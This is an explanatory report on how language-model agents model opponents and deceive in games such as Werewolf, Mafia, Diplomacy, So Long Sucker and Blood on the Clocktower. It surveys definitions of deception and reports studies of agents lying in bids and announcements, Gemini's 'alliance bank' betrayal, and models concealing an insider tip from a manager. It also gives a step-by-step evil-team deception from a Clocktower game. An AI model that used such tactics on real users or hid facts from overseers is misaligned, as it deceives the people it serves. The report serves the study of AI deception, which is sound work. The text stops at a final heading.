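# Opponent Modelling and Deceptive Persuasion by Language-Model Agents in Games

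## What it means to model an opponent and to deceive one

A language-model agent is a language model that receives the state of a game as text and returns messages and moves, often with a memory between turns. Researchers have had such agents play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances, and Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their role from the rest. To do well in either game, an agent needs opponent modelling, which means having some grasp of what the other players believe and how they will react. It also needs to be able to persuade them, and this persuasion is deceptive when it works by giving them a false belief.

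People who study games have often used these words loosely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, which found that 39% of them gave no formal definition of deception.

Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve each draw a card. Four cards are marked "villager" and one "werewolf", and each player sees only their own. Eve, played by a language-model agent, draws the werewolf card. The other four players may be people or agents. The five hold one discussion and then one vote. The villagers win if the werewolf gets more votes than anyone else. Otherwise, including in a tie, the werewolf wins. Before anyone speaks, a villager has equal reason to suspect each of the other four players, so each has a 25% chance of being the werewolf from that villager's point of view. Games like this, in which an informed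 minority hides from an uninformed majority that must find it through discussion and voting, are called social deduction games.

### What the agent may know about the others

An agent's opponent model is its representation of what another player believes, wants or will do. The agent may write the model out ("Ada distrusts Ben, and Dan will follow Ada") or leave it implicit in how it plays. An agent can also mislead without an opponent model. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* contrasts model-free deception, which an agent picks up by trial and error because it happens to win, with model-based deception, which targets how another player draws conclusions. The ruses that the Go program AlphaGo learned are an example of model-free deception.

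"Ada thinks that Ben is the werewolf" describes a first-order belief, which is about Ben's role. "Ada thinks that Eve thinks that Ben is the werewolf" describes a second-order belief, which is about another player's belief. Both matter to Eve. Her vote against Ben looks innocent if Ada thinks Eve sincerely suspects him, but it counts against Eve if Ada thinks Eve merely wants him gone.

Theory of mind is the general ability to attribute mental states and to predict behaviour from them. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff and finds mixed evidence that language models have the ability. In some studies, models outperformed people on questions with six levels of nested mental states, while in others, trivial changes to simple questions made them fail.

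### What the agent may say

Persuasion here means using words to get a listener to accept a claim or act in a certain way. Ada persuades when she sincerely argues that Eve agrees with everyone a little too quickly. Starace and colleagues use the word only for sincere cases like this one and contrast it with deception. The wider definition is more useful for Werewolf, where honest and dishonest players both try to win votes.

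If Eve says "I am a villager", she is lying, meaning that she believes the statement is false and makes it so that the listener will believe it. Philosophers dispute whether a liar must aim to be believed. Carson writes in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition requires an insincere statement. *Lying and Deception*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a case from Carson's book in which a witness gives false testimony to save his own life without caring whether anyone believes it. Carson's own definition instead requires the speaker to warrant the truth of the statement, that is, to promise or guarantee it. On that view it is doubtful whether Eve is lying, since everyone at the table knows that one of the five will falsely claim to be a villager. A definition based on belief and aim is more practical for counting lies in a game, because anyone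 can compare the claim with the card.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats whether every lie is also a deception as an open question. It points out that lying requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. A player can still deceive by omission, so not every deception is a lie.

A player can deceive without saying anything false, by telling a misleading truth. Suppose Ben says he suspects Cleo and, a minute later, says he suspects Dan. Eve remarks, "Ben has now accused two different people." Her remark is accurate, but it invites the others to conclude that Ben is desperately trying to save himself.

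Horn, in *Practice to deceive*, finds that philosophers, lawyers and business ethicists do not agree on what a bluff is or how it relates to lying. In this report, a bluff is a show of strength or resolve that the player's position does not support, as when Eve tells the table, "Vote me out if you want to lose."

A broken promise concerns the speaker's own later conduct. For example, an agent named Eve tells Cleo "I won't vote for you" and then votes for Cleo. If Eve meant to keep its word and later changed its plan, it broke a promise without lying. If it never meant to keep its word, it also lied. An observer can't determine which happened from the vote alone.

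### A definition of deception, and three cases to try it on

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed a definition in 2023 that fits artificial agents. As Starace and colleagues restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ when three conditions hold:

1. S causes T's decision, and does so intentionally.
2. T takes φ to be true, and it is false.
3. S does not itself believe φ.

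Belief and intention have a behavioural meaning here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would act differently if it had observed φ to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) apply the definition to a two-player game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. It defends or retreats, and an attacker sees this and decides whether to attack. The defender earns 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker wants to attack only weak defenders. An honest defender reveals its weakness by retreating, so it earns 3 when strong and 1 when weak, or 2.8 on average. A defender that always defends earns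 3 when strong and 2 when weak, or 2.9 on average, because the attacker learns nothing from its action and doesn't attack, since the defender is probably strong.

So the weak defender defends. The attacker then acts as though the defender were strong, and would attack if it saw that the defender was weak, so it has a false belief that the defender does not share. The defender also intended the attacker to hold back. If the attacker were bound to hold back whatever it saw, a weak defender could retreat and earn 3, so it would switch to the honest policy. Its reason for defending was therefore to prevent the attack. All three conditions hold, and we can establish this without examining the internal workings of either player.

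Suppose Cleo, a villager, mistakenly becomes convinced that Ben is the werewolf and says so, and Ada votes for Ben. Cleo meant to bring about that vote, and Ada's belief is false, but Cleo shares it. The third condition therefore fails, and Cleo has deceived nobody. S can meet this condition without believing that φ is false. A villager agent that accuses Ben at random, with no view about Ben's card, also meets it, and whether the agent has deceived anyone then depends on what it was trying to cause.

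Eve's remark about Ben's two accusations meets all three conditions for deception if Ada comes to believe that Ben is the werewolf and votes accordingly, and if Eve spoke in order to win that vote. Such cases may be common. Starace and colleagues report that a deceptive game character in related research used misdirection, which can pass a fact-check, 95.8% of the time and outright fabrication the rest of the time.

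In the third case, Eve says "I am a villager", but nobody believes the lie and all four vote for Eve. Eve has only attempted to deceive them. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020) summarises philosophers who likewise hold that deceiving requires success, while lying does not. Counting an agent's lies therefore does not measure how much it deceived.

Read literally, the definition covers cases in which the supposed deceiver did nothing to produce the false belief. Suppose Ada has wrongly concluded on her own that Ben is the werewolf, and Eve only urges her to stop hesitating and vote. All three conditions hold. Carson's rough formula, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, excludes this case. Starace and colleagues also exclude it when they adapt the definition to algorithms, because they require the algorithm to cause the target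 to accept φ. That stricter reading is better for games, where players form many false beliefs on their own.

Behaviour is also a coarse measure of belief. If Ada puts 40% on Ben and 20% on each of the other three, she votes for Ben exactly as she would if she were certain, so we can't tell from her vote how much anyone changed her belief.

### Predicting, using a prediction, and planning a change of mind

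Most tests of theory of mind ask the model about a story in which it takes no part. In the classic one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the model must say where Sally will look. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a model can pass by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. The paper calls such mappings from cues to behaviour associative theory of mind, as distinct from causal theory of mind, which treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour.

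A player can also use the prediction to decide whom to persuade. If the agent playing Eve expects Dan to copy Ada's vote, it can talk to Ada instead of Dan. For that, it only needs to know that the two votes tend to match. Planning theory of mind also requires the agent to work out which belief keeps Ada from voting as Eve wants, what remark would change that belief, and what Ada would do then. If the agent doesn't know what Ada believes, it has to find out first. An agent can be much better at some of these tasks than at others. In one experiment by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded a programmed listener far more often when it could read the listener's beliefs and preferences than when it had to ask about them.

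A second weakness of story tests is that small changes to the story can upset the results. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe one study in which GPT-4 solved about as many freshly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. They also describe one in which GPT-3.5 failed once a mislabelled bag became transparent, so that the character could see what was inside. Later work attributed many such errors to a poor grasp of what transparency implies, and spelling that out fixed many of them, so a wrong answer about a character's belief may come from misunderstanding the physical situation.

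Deceiving someone on purpose requires the idea of a false belief, so the same kind of scenario offered an early way to test for deception. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, July 2023) tested ten models, mostly of the GPT family, on such tasks. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive item, and the model plays someone who knows the answer and wants to prevent the theft. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98% of cases, while GPT-2 XL performed at chance across the tasks. In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick, so the model has to tell the truth to mislead him. GPT-4 succeeded in 12% of these cases, and in 70% when the prompt told it to reason step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge.

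These models are long out of date, and the results now matter mainly for what the design left out. The prompt spelled out who knew what and supplied the motive, as Shkolnikov (2026) objects in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The model chose between two given options. There was no actual burglar to deceive, so the experiment couldn't show whether the trick would have worked.

### What "deliberate" means

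Here, deception counts as deliberate when the agent's prediction of the listener's reaction is one of the causes of what it says. One can test for this by changing the prediction and seeing whether the message changes.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a closely related test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed. They gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

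The test can give the wrong result, because using words to fix an outcome always risks changing something else. GPT-4 translated a French text on making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user bomb-making. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was.

Intention in this sense also covers behaviour that isn't deliberate. For example, an agent might learn over thousands of training games to accuse whoever spoke last. It might have learned a different habit if accusations had never moved votes, so in a sense the habit exists to move votes. But the agent may not be predicting anything about Ada in the current game.

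None of this depends on whether the agent is conscious, since one can establish that the listener's knowledge affected its answer without settling that question. In an example from Shkolnikov, two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trader who had acted on an insider tip and now had to report to a manager. Their preference for concealing the tip was 33 and 13 percentage points higher, respectively, when the manager did not already know about it. The effect shrank to 8 points and 1 point when the question was framed negatively, so its size means little.

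### Lying within the rules

Eve's lies break no rule. The werewolf wins by hiding, and an agent that announced its card would be playing badly. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception that poker permits and sometimes requires, and distinguishes it from deception in everyday life because everyone at the card table understands that bluffing is part of the game. That understanding would not cover a false report by the agent to the person running the experiment.

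Eve's performance is evidence of what the model can do outside the game. An agent that can find out what Ada believes and turn it against Ben has a skill that a fraudster could use, and Starace and colleagues worry about this kind of transfer. The performance is much weaker evidence of what the model is inclined to do, because the card supplied the goal, which need not be the model's own. Context can also change the behaviour a lot. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and the motive from the room task, GPT-4 misdirected the other person in 0.4% of cases; after a prompt that encouraged unscrupulous scheming, it did so in 60%. How well a model lies as Eve is therefore a poor guide to how honest it will be elsewhere, such as with a customer.

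Suppose, then, that Eve makes the remark about Ben, Ada votes for Ben, and someone wants to say that the agent deliberately deceived her. They have four things to establish:

1. What the agent predicted. Before speaking, did it expect Ada to turn on Ben if someone brought up the two accusations?
2. What it said, and whether that was a lie, a misleading truth or something it believed.
3. What the listeners came to believe. Ada's suspicion of Ben may have risen from 25% to 40%, but it might have done so without Eve's help.
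4. Whether the prediction caused the message. If the agent makes the same remark when it expects Ada to defend Ben, the prediction was idle, however accurate it turned out to be.

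## Choosing a game and reading its results

How much of this an experimenter can establish depends on the game. In the five-player game, the cards show whether "I am a villager" is true, but nothing in the record shows whether Eve really suspected Ben. Before choosing a game, an experimenter should therefore ask which statements they can check. They also have to choose whether winning requires lying or only permits it, what the prompt tells the agent about deception, how long the game runs, and who the other players are.

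### What the game records, and whether it calls for lies

A program that runs a game can log every hidden fact, such as roles, cards and night-time kills, and anyone can later check the players' claims against the log. Diplomacy has no hidden roles. Its players negotiate in private and then write their orders in secret, so the log shows whether France kept a promise to Germany, but not whether France ever meant to keep it. Poker players say little about their cards and deceive mostly through their bets.

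Werewolf practically forces one side to lie, so lies in that game show little about whether an agent would choose to deceive. Imran tests models on the card game Coup because it leaves that choice to the players. A player may claim the powers of cards it does not hold, but an honest player can also win.

The table compares eight games. The experimenter chooses the prompt in all of them, so the fourth column gives only what players learn about deception from the ordinary rules.

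| Game | What the log can settle | Is lying needed to win? | What the rules tell players | Length | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf or Mafia | Roles, night kills, votes | In practice yes, for the hidden side | Werewolves must pass as villagers | A few rounds of discussion and voting | Informed minority against uninformed majority |
| Avalon | Roles, and who sabotaged each quest | In practice yes, for the evil side | Players may claim anything | Up to five quests | 5–10, in two teams |
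| Secret Hitler | Parties, and the policy cards each leader saw and passed on | In practice yes, for the fascists | Players may lie about their party and cards | Until one side has passed enough policies, or Hitler dies or takes office | 5–10, in two teams |
| Among Us | Roles, movements, tasks, kills | No, an impostor can win by killing unseen | Impostors must blend in | Until the crew finish their tasks, eject the impostors or are too few | Crew against one to three impostors |
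| Diplomacy | Orders, to compare with promises | No | No agreement binds anyone | Often 20 or more rounds of orders | Seven, each for itself |
| Poker | Cards and bets | No, though bluffing pays | Bets need not match cards | Minutes per hand, many hands per match | 2–10, each for itself |
| So Long Sucker | Chips and moves, to compare with promises | Winning takes betrayal, which need not involve a lie | No agreement binds anyone | About 17 turns with three chips each, 54 with seven | Four, each for itself |
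| Blood on the Clocktower | Roles, kills, and what each player's power told them | In practice yes, for the evil side | Players may claim anything | Several days and nights | Usually 5–15, in two teams |

### What the prompt asks for

An experimenter can order an agent to deceive, permit it to, say nothing about deception, or ask for honesty. Game prompts often permit deception in passing. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) uses a version of Mafia in which the prompt tells every player to win "whether through persuasion, deduction, deception, or careful timing", so lies told under that prompt don't count as unprompted.

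*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared agents permitted to deceive with agents told nothing about deception. Two agents bid for a client's contract, and each has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and timelines. GPT-4o plays both the client, which sees only the bids, and an auditor, which also sees the profiles and counts deceptive claims. The experiment covered six models and 50 contracts.

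When each agent submitted a single bid and the prompt did not mention deception, between 84% and 94% of bids contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. When the prompt permitted deception, the range was 90% to 98%. The rates were already too high to rise much, and with 50 contracts, a six-point difference is three bids. A finer measure of how much of the text was deceptive showed a larger change, rising for all six models and from 0.64 to 0.78 for GPT-5. Permission hardly affected how often models won, and no model won more than 12% of its contracts under either prompt.

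In a longer version, the bidders could question each other. When Kimi K2 played Qwen3-Max, permission to deceive raised the share of deceptive turns from 36% to 62%, while the win rate fell from 80% to 66%. Ying and colleagues conclude that restraint works better than constant fabrication. That conclusion is doubtful because both bidders were allowed to deceive, and when one lost, the other won unless the client rejected both.

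Each agent then read the transcript of a session and rewrote its own instructions once. GPT-5, still without permission to deceive, went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and its deception score rose from 0.64 to 0.78, the level that permission alone had produced. We may therefore be able to predict little from a prompt that omits deception once an agent has had time to find out what wins.

Guidance that favoured truthful strategies did not make the bidders honest either. Agents given this guidance deceived in fewer turns, about 40%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session under it, compared with about 3.7 for agents with no guidance.

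An auditor who compares bids with profiles will also count honest mistakes as deception. However, Ying and colleagues found evidence of deliberate deception. The reflections of agents without guidance included an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns for Gemini and 60% for Qwen.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tests in another way whether agents lie without being asked to. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, build industry and armies, raid their neighbours and use up a shared biosphere. Each turn, an agent announces whom it will attack next, if anyone. The experimenters compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did on the following turn. The announcements were false 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did.

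Most of the false announcements were empty threats or attacks on someone other than the named target. Attacks on a different target accounted for most of the increase, rising from 17% to 34% of announcements. Peace promises followed by an attack made up only 0.4% to 2%, though that share also depends on how often agents promised peace. Showing agents their neighbours' record of truthfulness left the overall rate about the same.

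The 44% includes every mismatch, so it may include honest changes of plan as well as lies. The 21-point rise is better evidence of lying, since an honest agent has no obvious reason to change its plans more often when it is allowed to lie.

### How long the game runs, and against whom

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players put chips on shared piles and capture them, and a player drops out when it has no chips and nobody will give it one. Players can make any deal they like, but only one can win, so every alliance has to end.

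In a January 2026 experiment of 162 games, the model that won more often depended on the length of the game. When each player had three chips and games lasted about 17 turns, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of games and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. When each player had seven chips and games lasted about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini won 90%. Testing only the short game would have led to the wrong conclusion about which model was stronger at the long one.

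Gemini may have won long games largely because it could still follow the board after 50 turns. A longer game requires more bookkeeping. The other two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, won none of the long games, and Kimi K2 sometimes lost track of who held which chips. Gemini's deceptions could also explain its wins, because they needed time to work. It offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promised to give them back, and later declared the bank closed. Giving every agent an exact written summary of the board each turn would help to separate the two explanations.

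The experiment included 16 games between four copies of Gemini, and the bank never appeared in them. The copies agreed to take turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the time. Self-play alone (games between copies of one model) would have missed Gemini's most striking trick. Self-play win rates also don't measure skill, because four copies of any model must average 25%. Cross-play (games between different models) avoids this problem, but its results depend on which opponents the experimenter chose.

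### What Mini-Mafia isolates

Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia reduces Mafia to a game that a single decision settles. It has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a random villager, and the detective always investigates the mafioso and learns their role. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion, speaking in random order, and vote without seeing each other's votes.

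The mafioso normally votes for the detective and the detective for the mafioso, so the remaining villager's vote decides the game. The mafioso has to deceive that villager, the detective has to disclose what it knows, and the villager has to work out which of them is lying. Skill at choosing victims or spotting a partner's hints doesn't affect who wins.

Costa and Vicente describe the result with one formula, in which *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning:

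ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the gap between them, with an average of 1. The mafioso won 35% of all 14,000 games, which corresponds to a gap of −0.6 with an average villager. At the same gap, the mafioso would win only 23% of games if *v* were 2. If *v* were 0, the villager would vote at random and the mafioso would win half the time whatever it said.

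If the gap is +0.6 instead, the mafioso beats an average villager 65% of the time and a villager with *v* = 2 77% of the time. So *v*, which Costa and Vicente call detection, measures how reliably a villager follows the more effective speaker. A high *v* helps the villager only when that speaker is the detective.

To test the formula, they fitted it to 112 combinations of models and predicted the other 28, repeating this until they had predicted all 140. The squared error was 77% smaller than from always guessing 50%. The fit was worst where the formula gave the mafioso a high chance of winning. They did not test the other 860 possible combinations of the ten models.

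Scores differ a lot by role. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini identified the mafioso in 85.7% of games, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 50.6%, about the same as a coin flip. Both models are now old, but the gap shows why a single score for "social skill" can mislead.

Because the speaking order was random, Costa and Vicente could also measure its effect. A mafioso that spoke last won 41% of games, six percentage points above the average, and detectives gained seven points from speaking last. Names had a slight effect too, with players called Bob winning 2.2 points more often than players called Diana. In a small experiment, a model could look like a better liar just because it happened to speak last more often, so experimenters should rotate seats and names.

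### Elo ratings and the Blood on the Clocktower tournament

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The evil players know each other, and one of them, the Demon, kills at night. By day, everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. Players also have powers, many of which give them information, and some of that information can be false.

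The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a tournament of this game and published the results in November 2026 as *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. The tournament had 386 games and cost about $20,000. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

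Elo ratings come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and every 400-point gap multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten. A 430-point gap gives odds of 10^(430/400), or about 11.9 to 1, which is a 92% chance of winning (11.9/12.9). Patel gives this 92% figure for how often GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 4.6.

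The classic method updates ratings after every game, in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. With a typical step size of 32, the favourite in this pairing would gain about 2.5 points for a win and lose about 29.5 for a defeat. Analysts can also fit all the ratings to all the results at once, so that the order of the games doesn't matter. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, does this. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, are rated 1747 and 1743, with margins of error of about 100 points each, so the gap between them is too small to show which is stronger.

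A model's rating also depends on which other models it plays against. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports a Werewolf tournament and warns that the last-placed model isn't necessarily bad, because the organisers had picked only models that already played reasonably well.

The larger problem for studying deception is that a single rating combines a model's results as good and as evil. On Clocktower Radio, Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%. Near the bottom of the ranking, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 mini at its low setting have almost the same rating, but DeepSeek won 37% of its evil games and GPT-5 mini won 23%. Foaster avoids this problem by computing a separate Elo rating for each role.

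The same issue affects Patel's ranking. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language summary of the tournament, reports that OpenAI's models gained their advantage when playing on the good side, where they were more sceptical of isolated evidence. When they had to lie, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed almost equally. A high rank may therefore reflect a model's ability to resist lies more than its ability to deceive.

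The best individual plays are impressive. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper was the Demon, and a teammate, Alex, was the Baron, whose power works even if the Baron is dead.

1. Harper claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives a clue about who is evil.
2. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex. "I'm expendable", Alex wrote, "especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good player who learns the role of whoever the group executes.
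3. Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex.
4. The real Undertaker used its power and announced that Alex had been the Baron.
5. The good players concluded that Harper was an honest Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, went on killing at night, and won.

Harper made a true accusation but lied about its source, and the good team's own power then made the lie credible. The private message is stronger evidence than the win, because Alex wrote down before the execution how a good player might react to it. But Patel chose the game because it was striking, so it shows what the model can do but not how often it does it.

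### Winning without deceiving anyone

A werewolf can win by staying quiet. Suppose Eve, the werewolf, says nothing and all five players vote at random, each for one of the other four. The villagers catch Eve only if she gets more votes than anyone else. She gets three or four votes in 13 of 256 cases and loses all of them. She gets exactly two votes in 54 of 256 cases and loses 7 in 18 of those, when the other three votes fall on three different people. In total she loses 34 of 256 cases, or 13%, and wins the other 87% without changing anyone's mind. An agent that talks a great deal and wins 85% of these games has therefore not shown that its talk helped.

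Choosing the right victim can also win games. Costa and Vicente consider a version of Mini-Mafia in which the mafioso can kill the detective. That leaves two villagers who know nothing, and if everyone votes at random, the mafioso wins two games in three. In the experiments, where the detective stayed alive, the mafioso won only 35%. Killing the detective could therefore raise the mafioso's win rate by about 30 percentage points before any discussion. In longer games, timing matters too, since a werewolf can kill a villager who has begun to suspect it before that villager persuades the others.

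An agent can also win because its opponents are weak. Llama 3.1 8B, playing the detective in Mini-Mafia, did not reveal its role in 70% of games, so the mafioso often had no accusation to answer. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 played the villager and heard the detective name the mafioso. It replied that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest the detective. The log records a win for the mafioso, but it's hard to say whether the mafioso's counter-accusation changed the villager's mind or the villager voted badly.

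Finally, the roles players draw can decide a game. In Blood on the Clocktower, executing the Saint, a good role, gives evil an immediate win, and one evil role can take over when the Demon dies. Clocktower Radio counts 61 executions of the Saint and 114 such takeovers in 1,322 games. Good won 60% of those games, so a model that drew the good side more often would look stronger than it is. For this reason, the leaderboard has each pair of models play mirrored games.

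Luck can't explain the largest gaps, though. If a coin toss decided a fifth of all games, even a perfect player would win only 90%, so with a true win rate of 92%, chance can decide at most 16% of games. A difference in play decides the rest. That difference could be better lying, but it could equally be better detection, better choices of whom to kill or a better memory for who said what.

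## Recording and scoring what the agent predicts about others

To find out whether an agent foresaw an event, an experimenter needs a record of what the agent predicted beforehand and a way to score that prediction, because a win rate doesn't show whether the agent foresaw anything.

### Where to look for an opponent model

Some agents keep notes between turns, such as a poker agent's notes on its opponents' habits. The agent reads its notes before it acts, so they can influence its play. But they are hard to score, because a note such as "Ben is cautious" doesn't predict anything specific.

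A table of suspicions is easier to score, since it gives a probability that each player holds each role. Either the agent or a program can fill it in. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program in a nine-player Werewolf game with three werewolves. After each claim, vote or death, the program adjusts the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), that a player holds a role. The adjustment is the product of three numbers: how much that kind of event matters, which direction it shifts the odds, and how credible its source is.

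Suppose Ada's table gives Ben a 25% chance of being the werewolf, Cleo accuses him, and accusations have a weight of 1. If Cleo's credibility in the table is 0.8, Ben's log-odds rise from −1.1 to −0.3, which is a 43% chance. If her credibility is 0.2, his chance rises only to 29%.

Anyone can trace why such a table changed, but the suspicions in it come from the program and may not match the agent's. When all the agents could see their tables, they acted against the top suspect only 21% of the time. The rate was 37% when only the villagers' side had tables and 9% when only the werewolves did. The low rate for werewolves is expected, since they have little reason to vote for each other.

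If an agent writes nothing down, an experimenter can still try to infer its opponent model from its choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had language models play an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a program playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The paper compared several formulas for predicting the employee's choices. One uses only the past rewards from each choice. Another tracks how often the employer inspects, and a third also allows for the employer reacting to what the employee does. The third formula best fitted both GPT-5 and human players, so GPT-5 played as though it expected its own choices to influence the employer.

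The formula that ranks first among several can still match an agent's play poorly. The formula that learns only from payoffs ranked first for GPT-4.1, but a simulated player using it worked in 59% of rounds, while GPT-4.1 worked in 5%. The experimenter should check that the top-ranked formula can reproduce the agent's play before drawing conclusions about the agent's opponent model.

### A separate model for each opponent

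Yu, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games*, built an agent that keeps a separate written model of each opponent. They tested it with GPT-4 in the party game Who is the Undercover. Four of the five players get the same word, such as "manga", and the fifth gets a related word, such as "animation". Players don't know at first whether they have the odd word. They take turns describing their words, without lying, and then vote on who is undercover.

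Each time an opponent speaks, the agent updates its models in five steps:

1. The model of that opponent guesses their role and word. If the opponent describes a medium that tells stories in visual panels, it might guess a regular player holding "manga", "comic" or "graphic novel".
2. The model criticises its own guess. Here, it objects that "graphic novel" usually implies a longer story.
3. It revises the guess and drops "graphic novel". The method allows two rounds of criticism and revision.
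4. A central validator, which is another use of the language model, checks the guesses about all the opponents against each other and the rules. If two players come out as undercover, at least one guess must be wrong, so the validator sends its objection back for revision.
5. The validator summarises the results for the part of the agent that decides what to say and do.

The feedback comes from the rules and from what players have said and done, since the agent can't see the hidden cards. The loop can therefore make the guesses more consistent without making them correct.

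Yu and colleagues compared this method with using a single model for all opponents. They tried five ways of prompting the agent to reason, in both roles, with 100 games for each combination. Separate models did better in nine of the ten comparisons, and the average gain was about five percentage points. A five-point gap between two sets of 100 games could easily be luck, so the consistency across comparisons is better evidence than any single gap.

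In Yu and colleagues' Avalon experiments, giving agents opponent models generally raised win rates on both sides. The good team won the quests more often under four of the five prompting methods, in one case 74% of the time instead of 56%. If the good team completes three quests, the Assassin, an evil player, can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. The Assassin's success rate rose even more, from between 59% and 71%, depending on how it reasoned, to between 89% and 92%. When the agent played Merlin, it escaped detection about 17% of the time with or without the models. The models probably didn't help because Merlin already knows who is evil. To stay hidden, Merlin has to predict whom the Assassin suspects, and a better guess at the Assassin's role doesn't help with that.

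### Working out what an opponent wants from its offers

In a negotiation, the hidden fact is usually a preference. Suppose two people are planning a holiday and must agree on a destination and a type of accommodation. A common way to describe what an offer is worth to one of them is

*U* = *W*₁*V*₁ + *W*₂*V*₂

Each *W* is how much an issue matters, with the weights adding up to 1, and each *V* is how much the person likes the option on offer, from 0 to 1. If the destination has a weight of 0.7 and the accommodation 0.3, and the person gives Paris a 1 and a hostel 0.5, then a Paris hostel is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

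*Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) asked eight language models to estimate all these numbers from one side's offers and their timing. Simple programs did the negotiating, on five subjects and for up to 20 rounds each time. The prompt stated that early offers show what a negotiator really wants and that people rarely change their position on issues that matter to them.

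The researchers compared the models with older methods based only on counting. In one of these, an issue gains 1 − *t* points whenever the opponent leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next, where *t* is the share of the time that has passed. If the opponent keeps Paris but switches from a hotel to a hostel a quarter of the way through, the destination gains 0.75 points. If the opponent then repeats the whole offer halfway through, both issues gain 0.5. The destination now has 1.25 of the 1.75 points, so its estimated weight is 0.71.

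To score an estimate, Kuru and colleagues ranked every possible deal by its estimated value and calculated the rank correlation with the true ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the subject was a car, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80 and the counting method 0.71. In the Island scenario, where the two sides' interests conflicted most, the counting method scored 0.90 and the language models scored from 0.58 to 0.85.

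Averaged over all five subjects, the counting method scores 0.78 and the best language model 0.76. Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models often outperform the classical methods, and on some subjects they do. Some language models were also better at estimating how much each deal was worth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical error of 0.13 for the car, compared with 0.24 for the counting method. Accurate estimates matter when an agent has to decide how large a concession to make.

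The negotiating programs in this test did not try to mislead anyone, so the test can't show how well a language model would cope with a negotiator that pretends to care about an issue in order to "give way" on it later. Such a negotiator would break the assumption that early offers are sincere.

### Scoring a probability

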